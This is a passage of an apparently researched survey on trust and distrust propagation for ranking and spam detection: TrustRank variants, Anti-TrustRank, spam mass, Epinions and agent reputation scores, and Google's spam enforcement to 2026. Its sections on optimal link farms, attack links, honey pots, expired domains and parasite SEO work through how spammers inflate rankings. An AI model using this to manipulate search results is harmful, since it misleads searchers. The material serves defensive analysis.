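MoleTrust, by Massa and Avesani, limits path length to a fixed maximum called the horizon. It first removes cycles from the network so that trust can't circulate, then spreads trust outward from one user, step by step, up to the horizon. Massa and Avesani worked with data from Epinions, a product review site where users could list the reviewers they trusted.

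In *Trust-aware Collaborative Filtering for Recommender Systems* (Massa and Avesani, 2004), spreading trust allowed the system to make more predictions without reducing their quality. Users who had rated few products benefited most. In their later *Trust-aware Recommender Systems*, methods that used trust were the most accurate and could still make predictions in many cases. Epinions data can show whether users agree with reviewers a few links away, but not whether those reviewers are honest, so a paid reviewer with popular opinions would look trustworthy.

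The most direct comparison of path lengths is *Trust and Distrust Aggregation Enhanced with Path Length Incorporation* (Verbiest, Cornelis and colleagues, 2012). It uses a network of 397,471 members and 2,697,705 trust ratings from CouchSurfing, a site where travellers find free places to stay. Verbiest and colleagues hid 10,000 of the ratings, one at a time, and tried to predict each from the others.

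| Paths used | Ratings they could predict | Average error (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Two links | 57.5% | 0.2893 |
| Up to three links | 66.8% | 0.2943 |
| Up to three links, with more weight on short paths | 66.8% | 0.2886 |

The third link allowed predictions for 937 more ratings and increased the average error by only 0.005. For members who know each other very well, that is a hundredth of one step on the site's scale, such as from "generally trust" to "highly trust".

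The longer paths seem to have done harm mainly by outweighing the shorter ones. When Verbiest and colleagues used only the shortest paths available for each pair of members, one of their two error measures fell slightly below its value for two-link paths alone, whichever of their basic methods they used to combine the paths. Pairs with a two-link path had the same predictions in both tests, so the ratings that only three-link paths could reach must have had slightly lower errors, by that measure, than the rest.

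Weights have to fall steeply with path length to keep a few short paths from being outweighed by many longer ones. Suppose two paths of two links and nine paths of three links connect a pair. If each path's weight is 1 divided by its length, the longer paths have three quarters of the total weight. Verbiest and colleagues got nearly their best results for a simple weighted average by dividing by the tenth power of the length, which would leave the longer paths in this example with only 7%.

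But when exactly one two-link path connected a pair, using it alone led to large errors more often than combining it with longer paths did. The best results overall came from adding longer paths in these cases and using only the shortest paths in all others.

CouchSurfing is still a limited guide because the test covers only paths of two and three links, and every hidden rating was between people who had met or at least had an opinion of each other. Such people probably have more friends in common than strangers do, so coverage for strangers would be lower. None of the three sites provides an independent check of who is honest, so their data can help in choosing how to combine paths but don't show how much spam lies three links from a search engine's seeds.

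### Google's distance from known good pages

Google has patented a method that ranks pages by distance. It first applied in October 2006, and Google's *Producing a ranking for pages using distances in a web-link graph* (2018) is a later version of the same patent. The method has four steps:

1. Choose n seed pages.
2. Give each link a length that depends on properties of the link and of the pages it connects.
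3. For each page, find the kth-closest seed and the shortest distance from that seed to the page. In the first claim, k is greater than 1 and less than n.
4. Calculate the page's score from this distance.

According to the patent, as quoted in a post on the blog deepakness, seeds should be reliable, cover many fields, and have many useful outgoing links. The two examples are the Google Directory and the New York Times.

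Using a k above 1 protects against a single bad endorsement. Suppose k is 2 and a spam page has obtained a link from one seed, so that its three nearest seeds are at distances of 1, 6 and 7. Its score depends on the second-closest seed, at distance 6, so a good page with distances of 2, 2 and 3 would rank higher. This fits the CouchSurfing finding that a single short path is a weak basis for trust. However, the method requires several seeds, and their paths may overlap. If many seeds link to the same message board, a spammer who posts a link there gets close to all of them.

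According to its description, the patent uses distances to save computing time, because a separate PageRank calculation for each seed takes too long when there are many seeds. TrustRank avoids this by restarting at all the seeds in a single calculation, but you can't tell from a page's total whether its trust came from one seed or fifty. Measuring distances to several seeds preserves some of that information. RPX's *Scalable system for determining short paths within web link network*, a companion patent, describes a system that splits the map of the web among many servers, which calculate the distances in parallel.

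A patent does not prove that Google uses the method. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's official position is that it does not use everything it patents and sometimes uses an idea differently from how the patent describes it.

The best evidence of what Google runs is still the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit in which the engineer Hyung-Jin Kim described PageRank in February 2025 as a signal of distance from a known good source. This signal feeds a quality score that depends mostly on the site and changes little from one search to another. The exhibit has no details on how Google measures the distance, which sources it treats as good, or whether it uses the kth-closest source.

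Jonathan Tang, a former Google engineer whom deepakness quotes, had earlier written that Google replaced the original PageRank in 2006 with a faster algorithm that gave roughly similar results. He said the original had to repeat its calculation until the scores settled, and the new one did not. His account matches the patent's date and method, though the quoted remarks don't mention the patent.

Google was therefore probably using some measure of distance from trusted pages in 2025. It is plausible but unconfirmed that it used the patent's exact method. The measure may also have limited influence. According to PPC Land (2025), a September 2025 court ruling in the same antitrust case stated that most of Google's quality signal comes from the page itself. The ruling also described PageRank in terms of the frequency and importance of links, which is closer to the original version than to Kim's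 description.

### Choosing α or a horizon from checked samples

TrustRank took its α of 0.85 from PageRank, which has no seeds, so the value wasn't chosen to keep trust near them. A better way to choose α is to measure how quickly the share of good nodes falls with distance from the seeds in the network being ranked. This involves calculating every node's shortest distance from a seed and having a person check a random sample of nodes at each distance.

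Suppose the checker looks at 100 nodes at each distance and finds 98 good at one step, 95 at two, 90 at three and 70 at four. If the system's users need at least 90% of trusted nodes to be good, a horizon of three steps seems right, though the true share at that distance could be about 84%, because 100 checks leave a margin of error of about six percentage points. Even if all 100 nodes had passed, up to about 3% of nodes at that distance could be bad. The 400 checks in this example are fewer than the 1,000 that Gyöngyi made to test TrustRank.

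The α^D limit can be used to choose α for a given horizon. For example, an α of about 0.56 or less is enough to leave at most 10% of trust for nodes four or more steps away, because α⁴ is then at most 0.1. This choice is cautious, since distant nodes usually get less trust than the limit allows. A higher α may also be safe, which can be checked by running the calculation with several values and adding up the trust that reaches those nodes.

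The reduction can vary from step to step. In the path sum, any set of weights that add up to 1 can replace (1−α)α^k. In the example, the share of good nodes falls slowly for three steps and then drops sharply. The weights could follow the same pattern, which no single value of α can produce. Designers should test whichever rule they choose on checked nodes that they did not use to choose it.

A search engine can also sample sites by trust score instead of distance. The scores reflect trust splitting and multiple paths, which distance ignores. In the AltaVista test by Gyöngyi and colleagues, 31% of the usable sites in the eleventh trust bucket were spam, compared with almost none in the top five. With such figures for every bucket, a search engine could estimate the chance that a site with a given score is good.

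Any such estimate goes out of date as the network changes. Spammers who discover that trust stops after three steps will try harder to get links within three steps of a seed, and the share of good nodes there will fall. The checks therefore need repeating, especially close to the seeds, where a bad node can do the most damage.

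## Using known bad nodes as well as good ones

Checking seed candidates also turns up bad nodes, which TrustRank only excludes from the seed set. Finding spam that nobody has checked requires using known bad nodes as evidence about their neighbours.

### Which way distrust should travel

Distrust should travel backward along links, from a known spam page to the pages that link to it. Owners control the links on their own pages, and if good pages seldom link to spam, then most pages that do are bad. Running TrustRank from known spam pages would instead send distrust forward along links. This would wrongly mark some good pages as bad, because their owners can't stop spam pages from linking to them.

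Whang, Jung and colleagues measured this in *Scalable Anti-TrustRank with Qualified Site-level Seeds for Link-based Web Spam Detection* (2020), using data from Naver, South Korea's most popular search engine. Ten experts spent about three months labelling two samples of the web. The first has 856,404 pages, of which 5.5% are spam.

| Links from | To normal pages | To spam pages |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pages | 3,639,884 | 2,157 |
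| Spam pages | 73,049 | 214,311 |

A quarter of the spam pages' links go to normal pages, so a link from a spam page is weak evidence that the linked page is spam. But 99% of the links to spam pages come from other spam pages.

This is partly due to the labelling. When a spammer posts an advertisement on a normal site's message board, the experts label that posting a spam page, so its link to the spammer's own site counts as spam linking to spam. The pattern does not hold when whole sites are the nodes. Of the 22,310 links to spam sites, 79% come from normal sites, mostly through such postings and pages planted by hackers, so propagating distrust backward between sites would mainly penalize normal sites that had been abused.

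### Anti-TrustRank

Anti-TrustRank, introduced in 2006, applies the backward rule. It uses the inverse PageRank formula with the restarts moved to known spam, so the distrust score u of page p is

u(p) = α · Σ u(q)/ι(q) + (1−α) · b(p)

where the sum again runs over the pages q that p links to, and ι(q) counts the pages that link to q. With m known spam pages, b(p) is 1/m for each of them and 0 for all other pages.

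In the earlier three-page example, A and B are good, C is spam, and B links to C by mistake. If C is the known spam page and α is 0.85, the distrust scores are 0.33 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.29 for C, so both good pages score worse than the spam page. B receives all the distrust that C passes back, and A receives all that B passes back because it is the only page that links to B. If B removes its link to C, the scores of both good pages drop to zero. Such a small network exaggerates the effect, but a single careless link can clearly raise the distrust scores of a good page and the pages that link to it.

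In its first test, Anti-TrustRank started from 40 spam pages in a crawl of 18.5 million pages from the .uk domain. Pages counted as spam if their addresses contained words such as "viagra" or "casino", and these pages made up 0.28% of the crawl. Anti-TrustRank typically found spam with much higher precision than TrustRank did from 40 good seeds, and the spam it found had over six times the average PageRank. Adding more spam seeds helped a great deal. However, the same word list was used to find candidates for the spam seeds and to judge the results, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method finds spam with less obvious addresses.

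The Naver data provide a better test because people labelled every page. Whang and colleagues assumed that experts could check only a small number of pages. They counted a page as spam if it had any distrust or, for TrustRank, if it had no trust. The table shows the results on the first sample with 10,000 pages checked.

| Method and choice of pages to check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| TrustRank, pages with the highest PageRank | 8% | 99.8% |
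| Anti-TrustRank, pages with the highest PageRank | 95% | 34% |
| Anti-TrustRank, sites with the highest PageRank | 97% | 57% |
| Anti-TrustRank, sites that a classifier rated likely spam | 97% | 82% |

TrustRank's precision was poor because its seeds reached so few pages that almost all the others counted as spam under the rule. The comparison therefore doesn't show that TrustRank ranks pages badly.

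The Anti-TrustRank rows show how much the choice of spam seeds matters. With the classifier's help, checking 4,000 pages identified 33,088 of the 47,301 spam pages. Distrust reaches many spam pages because they link densely to one another. But the classifier first had to learn from labelled sites, perhaps a tenth of all sites, so the last row may have needed more human work than checking those 4,000 pages.

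### Spam mass

Spam can also be found without any known spam, by asking how much of a page's PageRank good pages can account for. Gyöngyi, Berkhin and colleagues proposed this in *Link Spam Detection Based on Mass Estimation* (2006). PageRank is a sum of contributions, because every page starts with the same allowance of (1−α)/N and passes part of it along its links. To find the good contribution r⁺(p), one runs PageRank again with the allowance only on known good pages. The relative spam mass of page p is the share that remains unexplained:

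m(p) = 1 − r⁺(p)/r(p)

Suppose pages X and Y each have links from 20 pages, which have no other links in or out. If α is 0.85 and PageRank is measured in units of the allowance, both have a PageRank of 1 + 20 × 0.85, or 18. Y is good, and all 20 of its links come from good pages, but only two of those pages are known to be good, so r⁺(Y) is 1.7 and its spam mass is 0.91. X is spam. It has 19 links from spam pages and one from a known good page whose owner was tricked into adding it, so r⁺(X) is 0.85 and its spam mass is 0.95.

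X and Y look almost equally bad because only a small share of good pages are known. The correction raises the known good pages' combined allowance to γ, the estimated share of good pages in the whole web. This makes r⁺(p) equal to γ·t(p), so spam mass becomes a comparison of a page's trust score with its PageRank. If one good page in ten is known, the correction multiplies r⁺ by ten. Y's spam mass then falls to 0.06 and X's to 0.53.

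Scaling doesn't help a good page that can't be reached by links from any known good page, because its spam mass is 1 however large γ is. The same is true of any unchecked page without incoming links, so the measure is informative only for pages with a high PageRank. The team used it to identify tens of thousands of heavy cases of link spamming in Yahoo's map of web hosts.

### Combining trust and distrust

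Ideally, a page would gain trust when good pages link to it and lose trust when it links to bad ones. Burdisso and colleagues tried this combination on news sites. It classified 59.4% of their 2,117 labelled sites correctly, compared with 82.0% for the method that spread both good and bad labels forward. But the two methods ranked sites about equally well. On sites whose labels were withheld, the combination's rank correlation with NewsGuard's ratings was 0.68, compared with 0.67 for the forward method.

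The trust and distrust parts of a combined score are on different scales. Trust adds up over a site's incoming links, while distrust is an average over its outgoing links, so zero is not a sensible dividing line between reliable and unreliable sites. A designer needs to choose the weights and the threshold using sites whose reliability has already been checked.

The forward method's success also shows that the rule from web spam does not always hold. Unreliable news sites cite one another much more often than popular sites cite them, so a link from an unreliable site may carry some information. Distance still matters, since the team got its best results with α below 0.5 whichever direction the labels travelled.

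### Trust and distrust on Epinions

On a rating site, members can state distrust directly. Guha, Kumar and colleagues studied the review site Epinions in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (2004). Epinions paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, and many reviewers tried to game the system. Partly in response, the site added distrust ratings about six months after launch. The data contain 131,829 members and 841,372 trust and distrust ratings, 85% of them trust.

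The team considered four ways for trust to pass from one member to another:

- Direct: if Ann trusts Bob and Bob trusts Cy, Ann should trust Cy.
- Co-citation: if Ann and Dee both trust Bob, and Dee also trusts Eve, Ann should trust Eve.
- Transpose: if Ann trusts Bob, Bob should have some trust in Ann.
- Coupling: if Bob and Cy trust the same people, someone who trusts Bob should trust Cy.

They tested the first two separately and all four together, with weights of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. They also compared three treatments of distrust. Let C be the table used to spread opinions by one step, and let G and B be the tables of good and bad ratings. The first uses only G. The second spreads trust over k steps and then applies everyone's good and bad ratings once, which gives C^k(G − B). The third builds C from G − B, so distrust spreads at every step.

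With three ways of combining steps and three ways of turning a score into a yes or no, this made 81 schemes. Guha and colleagues hid 3,250 ratings one at a time and had each scheme guess whether the hidden rating was trust or distrust. Always guessing "trust" would be wrong only about 15% of the time, so they also reported errors on a balanced set of 498 trust and 498 distrust ratings. The table gives the errors on the balanced set for all four kinds of step together, after 20 steps.

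| Treatment of distrust | One cutoff based on the site's overall share of trust | Verdict copied from similarly scored members |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 50.0% | 18.0% |
| Applied once | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Spread at every step | 28.4% | 18.0% |

The second column uses a more sophisticated rule, which sorts the members the user has already rated by their scores, finds where the target falls among them, and gives it the majority rating among those nearby. This brings in the user's own distrust ratings even in the first row, which is why ignoring distrust seems to add so few errors there. Over all 3,250 ratings, the best scheme, which applied distrust once, was wrong 6.4% of the time.

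Applying distrust once was the best treatment in all nine comparisons that used only the final step. When Guha and colleagues instead added up the results of all steps, giving later ones less weight, no treatment was consistently best. They still recommend applying distrust once because they consider it robust and easy to compute. The test covered a narrow range, because most of the hidden pairs were only two links apart.

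### Is an enemy's enemy a friend?

When distrust spreads at every step, multiplication turns two negatives into a positive. If Ann distrusts Bob and Bob distrusts Cy, Ann ends up trusting Cy. Guha and colleagues think this is reasonable if Ann's values are opposed to Bob's. But Ann may just consider Bob a poor judge. If Bob thinks the same of Cy, perhaps Ann should distrust Cy even more. The ratings alone don't show whether Ann objects to Bob's values or his judgment.

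Multiplication also gives wrong results in loops. If Ann trusts Bob, Bob trusts Cy, and Cy distrusts Ann, multiplying around the loop implies that Ann distrusts herself. Repeated rounds can even reverse opinions she has stated outright. With direct steps only and the single cutoff, spreading distrust repeatedly was wrong on 36.5% of all the hidden ratings, more than twice the error rate of always guessing "trust".

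That counts against treating an enemy's enemy as a friend, at least as a general rule. The team also proposed a formula for the opposite rule, in which distrust adds up, but reported no results for it. Applying distrust only once avoids the question because it ignores whom a distrusted person distrusts.

### Smearing honest nodes

Once bad ratings count, an attacker can use them against honest nodes. Epinions reviewers competed for readers, so they had a motive to give good rivals distrust ratings. The prediction test can't detect this because it treats every hidden rating as correct, including malicious ones.

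How easily an attacker can smear an honest site depends on the direction in which distrust travels. If it flows forward along web links, the attacker needs nobody's cooperation. Suppose 2% of the links from a reliable site with a score of 1, and all the links from an unreliable site with a score of −1, point to an honest, unchecked site. With an α of 0.4, the forward method of Burdisso and colleagues gives the honest site a score of 0.4 × (0.02 − 1), or about −0.39, and so classifies it as unreliable. Anyone who owns a known bad site could do this to a rival that few sites link to.

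Under Anti-TrustRank, the attacker has to get the honest page to link to spam. This is harder, but spammers already do it to gain trust. The link then harms the page in two ways, by leaking some of its trust to the spam and by passing distrust back to it.

Applying distrust only once, as on Epinions, also limits the damage from smearing. Only good ratings determine how much a member's opinions count, so smearing a member doesn't reduce their influence. However, a cheat whom some people still trust keeps that influence too. EigenTrust prevents smearing altogether by discarding negative totals.

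### Negative ratings between software agents

A recent system takes the risk of letting bad ratings count. Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, proposes reputation scores for software agents that hire one another, with flags for spam or malicious behaviour. The author works at robutler.ai, an agent company. Each agent has a separate score for each topic. For a single topic, and without the extra credit that TrustFlow gives for reputation earned elsewhere, the equation is

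t = α(Tt − βNt) + (1−α)d

where N is the table of flags and β sets how much they count. Here d is based on each agent's published content, so the restarts do not go to seeds that a person has checked.

Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most α(1+β), so the scores are certain to settle if α(1+β) is below 1. With α at 0.85, β must be below about 0.18. Seliuchenko uses 0.15, which gives 0.9775. Cutting the error to a thousandth could then take 304 rounds, compared with 43 without flags. A lower α allows a larger β. With α at 0.5, the scores are certain to settle for any β below 1.

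Even with a small β, an attacker can lower a rival's score somewhat with false flags. The proof assumes that each reporter's flags add up to 1, so an attacker who flags only one rival lowers that rival's score by 0.85 × 0.15, or about 13%, of the attacker's own score. An equally reputable agent that endorses ten others equally gives each of them 8.5% of its own score, so one false flag can cancel one and a half such endorsements. Flags count for more when the reporter has a good reputation, which weakens new false accounts but not an attacker who has patiently earned trust. Flags backed by cryptographically signed responses carry six times the weight of others, although a signature can prove only what an agent answered, not that the answer deserved a flag.

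The test used 50 made-up agents, two of them malicious. Flagging those two cut their reputation by 60–66% and left the ranks of legitimate agents unchanged. Seliuchenko also simulated four attacks, such as rings of agents that endorse one another, and reports that they lowered precision by at most 4 percentage points. Precision is the share of the top five results that come from the right field, averaged over ten queries, so 4 points is two results out of 50. A malicious finance agent that appears in a finance search counts as a correct result, so precision is a poor measure of resistance to attack.

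None of the four attacks involves false flags against an honest agent, although Seliuchenko acknowledges that the defence depends on accurate flags. An operator could have a person check each flag before it counts. A false flag would then succeed only if the checker made a mistake, but every check would take human attention that these methods are meant to save.

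## How false nodes gain trust by attaching near the seeds

An attacker can make any number of web pages or accounts to gain undeserved trust. These are called false nodes, or Sybils. With restarts only at the seeds, false nodes start with no trust, and linking them to one another doesn't give them any. The attacker first needs an attack link, which is a link or good rating from an honest node to a false one. For example, a link to the attacker's casino page in a comment on a respected blog is an attack link if the search engine counts it.

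### The best link farm

A link farm is a group of pages linked together to raise the score of one target page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out which farm does best under ordinary PageRank. It has k boosting pages that link only to the target. The target links back to them, and every attack link leads to the target. The trust that the attack links carry into the farm, before damping, is called the leakage, λ. The target's score is

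[αλ + (1−α)(αk + 1)/N] / (1−α²)

where N is the number of pages on the whole web. The first term comes from the attack links. The second comes from the small allowance that PageRank gives every page, and it grows with the size of the farm. With α at 0.85 and 10,000 boosting pages, the second term alone gives the target about 4,600 times the average score, without a single link from an honest page.

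Restarting only at the seeds removes the allowance, so the second term vanishes and the target's score is

t = αλ/(1−α²)

The number of boosting pages no longer appears in the formula, so a farm with one boosting page does as well as a farm with a million. The target receives αλ from outside and passes its own score, t, to the boosting pages. Together they hold αt and pass α²t back, so t = αλ + α²t, which gives the formula above.

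| | α = 0.85 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target with no farm | 0.85λ | 0.50λ |
| Target of the best farm | 3.06λ | 0.67λ |
| All the attacker's pages together, at most | 5.67λ | λ |

The last row holds for any number of attacker pages, linked in any way, provided none of them is a seed. Let S be the total trust on these pages. All of it arrives either over attack links or from the attacker's other pages, and damping multiplies both by α, so S is at most α(λ + S). Solving for S shows that it is at most αλ/(1−α).

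To reach this limit, the attacker has to avoid losing trust. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, gives the total PageRank of any group of pages as the group's allowance plus what flows in from outside, minus what flows out through links and what is lost on pages with no links. Using seeds reduces the attacker's allowance to zero. The attacker can do little to increase the inflow except find more attack links, but can easily avoid linking to outside pages or leaving pages without links.

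Even the best farm leaves almost half of its trust on boosting pages that nobody is meant to visit. Du, Shi and Zhao (2007), in *Using Spam Farm to Boost PageRank*, note that if pages may link to themselves, the best target links only to itself. It would then keep the full 5.67λ. TrustRank ignores self-links, but two spammers can get the same result by having their targets link only to each other. If each target has leakage λ, each scores 5.67λ instead of 3.06λ. The limit still holds, because their combined leakage is 2λ.

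### One attack link worked through

Suppose a trusted page scores 0.01 and has 20 links, one of which leads to a farm. The leakage is 0.01/20, or 0.0005. The table compares the farm with an honest page that gets all its outside trust from a link on the same trusted page and links only to sites that don't link back.

| | α = 0.85 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest page | 0.00043 | 0.00025 |
| Farm's target | 0.00153 | 0.00033 |
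| Whole farm | 0.00283 | 0.00050 |

With α at 0.85, the farm's target scores 3.6 times as high as the honest page, which would need three or four such links to match it. With α at 0.5, the target scores only a third higher. This is another argument for a low α, even though it gives less trust to good pages far from the seeds.

The leakage can vary, because someone who can post one comment on a page can often post ten. Du and colleagues found that the 2005 proof, which concluded that every attack link should lead to the target, had overlooked this. In their six-page counterexample, adding a link from the hijacked page to a boosting page, alongside its link to the target, raised the target's PageRank from 0.4223 to 0.4245. They conclude that, under realistic assumptions, hijacked pages should link to the target and to all the boosting pages.

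That gain is tiny, but it can be much larger on a page with many honest links. Suppose the trusted page has 19 honest links and its score stays at 0.01 whatever the attacker adds. With α at 0.85, the target's score depends on the number of attack links as follows:

| Attack links on the page | Target's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.0027 |
| 10 | 0.0091 |

Ten comments raise the target's trust score almost to that of the trusted page. TrustRank merges repeated links between the same two pages, so the attacker points one link at the target and the other nine at different boosting pages. The boosting pages help only by receiving these extra links. If the nodes are whole sites, as in the AltaVista test, the attacker needs a separate site for each extra link.

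### What closeness to a seed is worth

An attack link passes on the linking page's trust score divided by that page's number of links. Each of TrustRank's 178 seeds scores at least 0.15/178, or 0.00084, from restarts alone. If one of a seed's 20 links leads to a spam farm, the farm's target page scores at least 0.00013, about 4,000 times the average in a network of 31 million sites. Under ordinary PageRank, a spammer with no attack links would need roughly 8,700 boosting pages to reach the same multiple.

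Links from pages further from the seeds pass on much less trust. Suppose every page has 20 outgoing links and gets trust through a single path from one seed. Each step away from the seed then multiplies trust by 0.85/20, or about 0.04. To match one link from the seed itself, the attacker would need about 24 links from pages one step away, or about 550 from pages two steps away.

An attacker can raise a page's score under ordinary PageRank by creating more pages that link to it, which is easy to do. With TrustRank, the attacker needs links from trusted pages, which are scarce, and links from the pages closest to a seed usually raise its score the most.

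### Comments, honey pots and bought links

Attack links are easiest to create on pages where anyone can write. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel, in a paper collected in Davison's *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (2005), describe how a spammer can write a simple program that visits random blogs and wikis and posts comments with links. The links are meant for search engines to find, so it doesn't matter whether anyone clicks on them.

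Blog owners can require registration, limit how fast comments arrive, or ban links from comments. By 2005 Google, Yahoo and MSN Search had also agreed on a "nofollow" tag, which marks a link that search engines should not count as an endorsement. If a search engine respects the tag, no trust leaks through that link. But the tag also discards honest commenters' recommendations, and it only works if site owners use it. Yahoo's search blog had announced the tag but was not using it when Mishne and colleagues wrote their paper.

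An attacker loses little trust by using a honey pot, a page that attracts links by offering something useful. If the honey pot's only link leads to the farm's target, the target scores 2.60λ, compared with 3.06λ for a direct attack link. The honey pot is also harder to spot than a direct link, because someone who follows the link from the trusted page finds a useful page. The spies described in EigenTrust use the same trick, serving good files and vouching for partners that don't.

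Attackers can also pay for links. Google's current spam policies forbid exchanging money, goods or services for links meant to affect rankings, including sending someone a free product in return for a review with a link. Paid links are allowed if the seller marks them as "nofollow" or "sponsored". Link data alone doesn't show whether an unmarked link was paid for.

TrustRank gives site owners little reason to refuse to sell links to spammers. A page's score depends on who links to it, so selling a link hardly lowers the seller's own score, though it does reduce the trust the page passes to the other sites it links to. Anti-TrustRank would give the seller a reason to refuse, because distrust would spread from the spam back to the page that links to it.

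### Expired domains

When a spammer takes over a lapsed domain name, the honest links people made to it years ago all become attack links at once, without anyone editing the linking pages. The total trust these links carry is λ, which can be far more than a spammer could collect by posting comments.

Google (2024) introduced a specific policy against expired domain abuse in March 2024. It covers buying an expired domain mainly to manipulate rankings and filling it with content of little value. One of Google's examples is casino content on the former site of an elementary school. Buying an old domain for an honest new project is allowed, so enforcing the policy requires judging the buyer's purpose.

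Tarre (2026), in *Cyber criminals spend USD $7 million on expired domains*, reports that people re-registered about 65,000 expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, nearly 20% of newly observed domains on a typical day. Many buyers may have had legitimate plans, so these figures don't measure the number of attacks.

Inherited reputation can be expensive. The network security company Infoblox confirmed that a criminal buyer it calls Sable Squirrel paid more than $430,000 for roughly 160 expired domains, or about $2,700 each. From these purchases, Infoblox estimated that the buyer spent over $7 million in total, the most it has attributed to any single actor for domains. Tarre puts the number of domains at more than 10,000, which suggests an average of around $700, so the domains Infoblox could price individually were probably among the more expensive ones.

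The $7 million is therefore a rough figure, and it paid for more than links. Infoblox says it also bought the domains' long registration history, their remaining visitors, and other signs of reputation that many security systems still accept. But a new domain usually costs a few dollars a year, so someone who pays $2,700 for an old one must expect its past to be worth a great deal.

Chatbots that search the web can have the same problem. TechRadar's *Criminals and scammers are using hacked websites and expired domain names* describes ChatGPT answers that cited hacked sites and former charity domains turned into gambling sites. This can happen to any chatbot that gives weight to a domain's past reputation, or relies on search results ranked that way, even if it doesn't use TrustRank.

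### Spam on a reputable site

An attacker can sometimes put a page on a site that people already trust, without needing an attack link. The search industry calls this "parasite SEO" (SEO is search engine optimisation, the work of raising a site's rank). It works best when a ranking system scores whole sites. In the earlier example, a farm's target with one link from a trusted node scored 0.0015. If that node is a whole site and every page shares its score, a spam page on the site gets the full 0.01, over six times as much.

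Google's ranking has a similar weakness, though it is more complicated than a single trust score. According to its policies, Google generally presumes that individual pages, including new ones, match the quality of the rest of the domain. A casino review on a medical site can therefore benefit from the reputation of the medical articles.

The host doesn't always agree to this. 404 Media found spam blogs on hijacked parts of the domains of Stanford University, the US broadcaster NPR and the US government's vaccines.gov. The main sites were still active and reputable. The NPR blog used an address that seems to have been left over from a 2014 project.

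In other cases a company buys the whole site. According to Press Gazette's *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands*, anonymous former employees of Clickout Media said the company filled news sites with AI-written articles and casino links and then abandoned them. They estimated that it had done this to hundreds of sites. Buying a site gives the company its entire trust score and, if the site is a seed, its restarts as well.

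Google's site reputation policy, also introduced in March 2024, covers third-party pages that a site publishes mainly because the site's established reputation will help them rank. Google permits other outside content, including syndicated news, opinion columns, reader forums and advertising aimed at the publication's own readers.

Human reviewers decide the difficult cases. They check whether the page matches the rest of the site in design and quality, names a responsible author, and contains text that also appears elsewhere. In one of Google's examples, a business publication carries an unsigned article promoting CBD oils, copied from an online marketplace and not linked from any of the publication's sections. Google would probably act against the article. It would probably not act against a news site's cooking section written by a named freelancer, even one with paid links to grocery shops,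 if the site's editors oversee the section.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Google can respond in two ways to a section of a site that relies on its host's reputation. A human reviewer can apply a penalty, called a manual action, that demotes the section, or Google can treat the section as a separate site. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) explains that the second approach is not a penalty and prevents the section from getting a boost just because of the main site. In a trust network, this amounts to splitting one node into two, so the section has to earn its own score.

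In January 2025, Google extended its enforcement of the policy to German sites (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025). Publishers objected that sponsored sections and product reviews with paid links were a normal source of income. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation. It concerned news outlets that carry content from commercial partners, according to Berry (2025) in *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim*. A company that breaches the law in question, the Digital Markets Act, can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

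According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions under this policy stopped affecting searchers in the European Economic Area on 30 August 2026. For these searchers, Google may instead separate the section so that it ranks independently over time. Manual actions still apply elsewhere, so the same page can now rank differently depending on where the searcher is, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*.

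In Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), a Commission spokesman says the old approach "unfairly penalised publishers". Google says that applying the Digital Markets Act too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results. Separating a section is gentler on honest publishers but slower. Google says a separated section doesn't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals, so a spammer who needs only a few weeks of traffic may still profit.

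Google also improves its automatic spam detection through periodic updates. Google's Search Status Dashboard lists one spam update in 2025, which began in August and took almost 27 days to roll out. It lists three between March and August 2026, each taking less than three days. A fourth began in September and finished in October, according to *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (Schwartz, 2026).

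Google could release updates more often without catching more attack links. The August 2025 update did not target link spam, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2025). The dashboard gives each update's dates and duration but not the number of sites affected. *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that some search specialists think manual actions also became more common in autumn 2026, but their impression is weak evidence of a real increase.

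PPC Land's *Google's third spam update of 2026 hits every language and region* (2026) reports that on 15 May 2026 Google formally extended its spam policies, which already covered ordinary results, to AI Overviews and AI Mode, the parts of its search engine that generate answers.

### How these attacks show up in the data

Large, simple farms are the easiest to find. Programs often build them from a template, so thousands of pages have exactly the same number of links. On the web as a whole, the number of links per page follows a fairly smooth distribution, so an unexpected spike at one number stands out. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report earlier work in which the vast majority of pages in such spikes were spam. More sophisticated spammers avoid regular patterns.

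One test for trust circulating inside a group is to divide the group's total score by the part that arrives from outside. With seeds, a farm that loses no trust holds αλ/(1−α) and receives αλ, so the ratio is 1/(1−α), or 6.7 when α is 0.85. No group without a seed can exceed this ratio. Blogs that often cite each other can also come close to it, so a high ratio justifies human review but doesn't prove that the group is a farm.

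Another approach looks at a page's supporters, the pages from which a reader could reach it by following links. *Web Spam Detection* uses the number of supporters at each distance to identify link spam. A page that relies on a link farm is likely to have many supporters one or two links away and few beyond that, whereas a popular page usually gains more supporters with each step back.

Spam mass, which compares a page's PageRank with its trust, works well against farms that depend on size. On the AltaVista data, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina used it to flag about 25,000 of the 31 million sites, and about 95% of these were targets of very large farms. Spam mass works poorly against a small farm with a link from a seed, because the farm's trust is then high compared with its PageRank. Using seeds in a search engine gives spammers a reason to build this kind of farm.

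The most effective link attack may look like unrelated pages recommending the same page. In *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs*, Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail (2011) consider attackers who control only the links on their own pages and want to raise the PageRank of someone else's page. They prove that each attacker should link only to that page, not to other attackers. Under their formulas, if the web contains only the target page and 100 attackers, and α is 0.85, direct links alone raise the target's PageRank to 86 times its starting value. If the attackers also all link to one another, it rises to only about 6 times that value.

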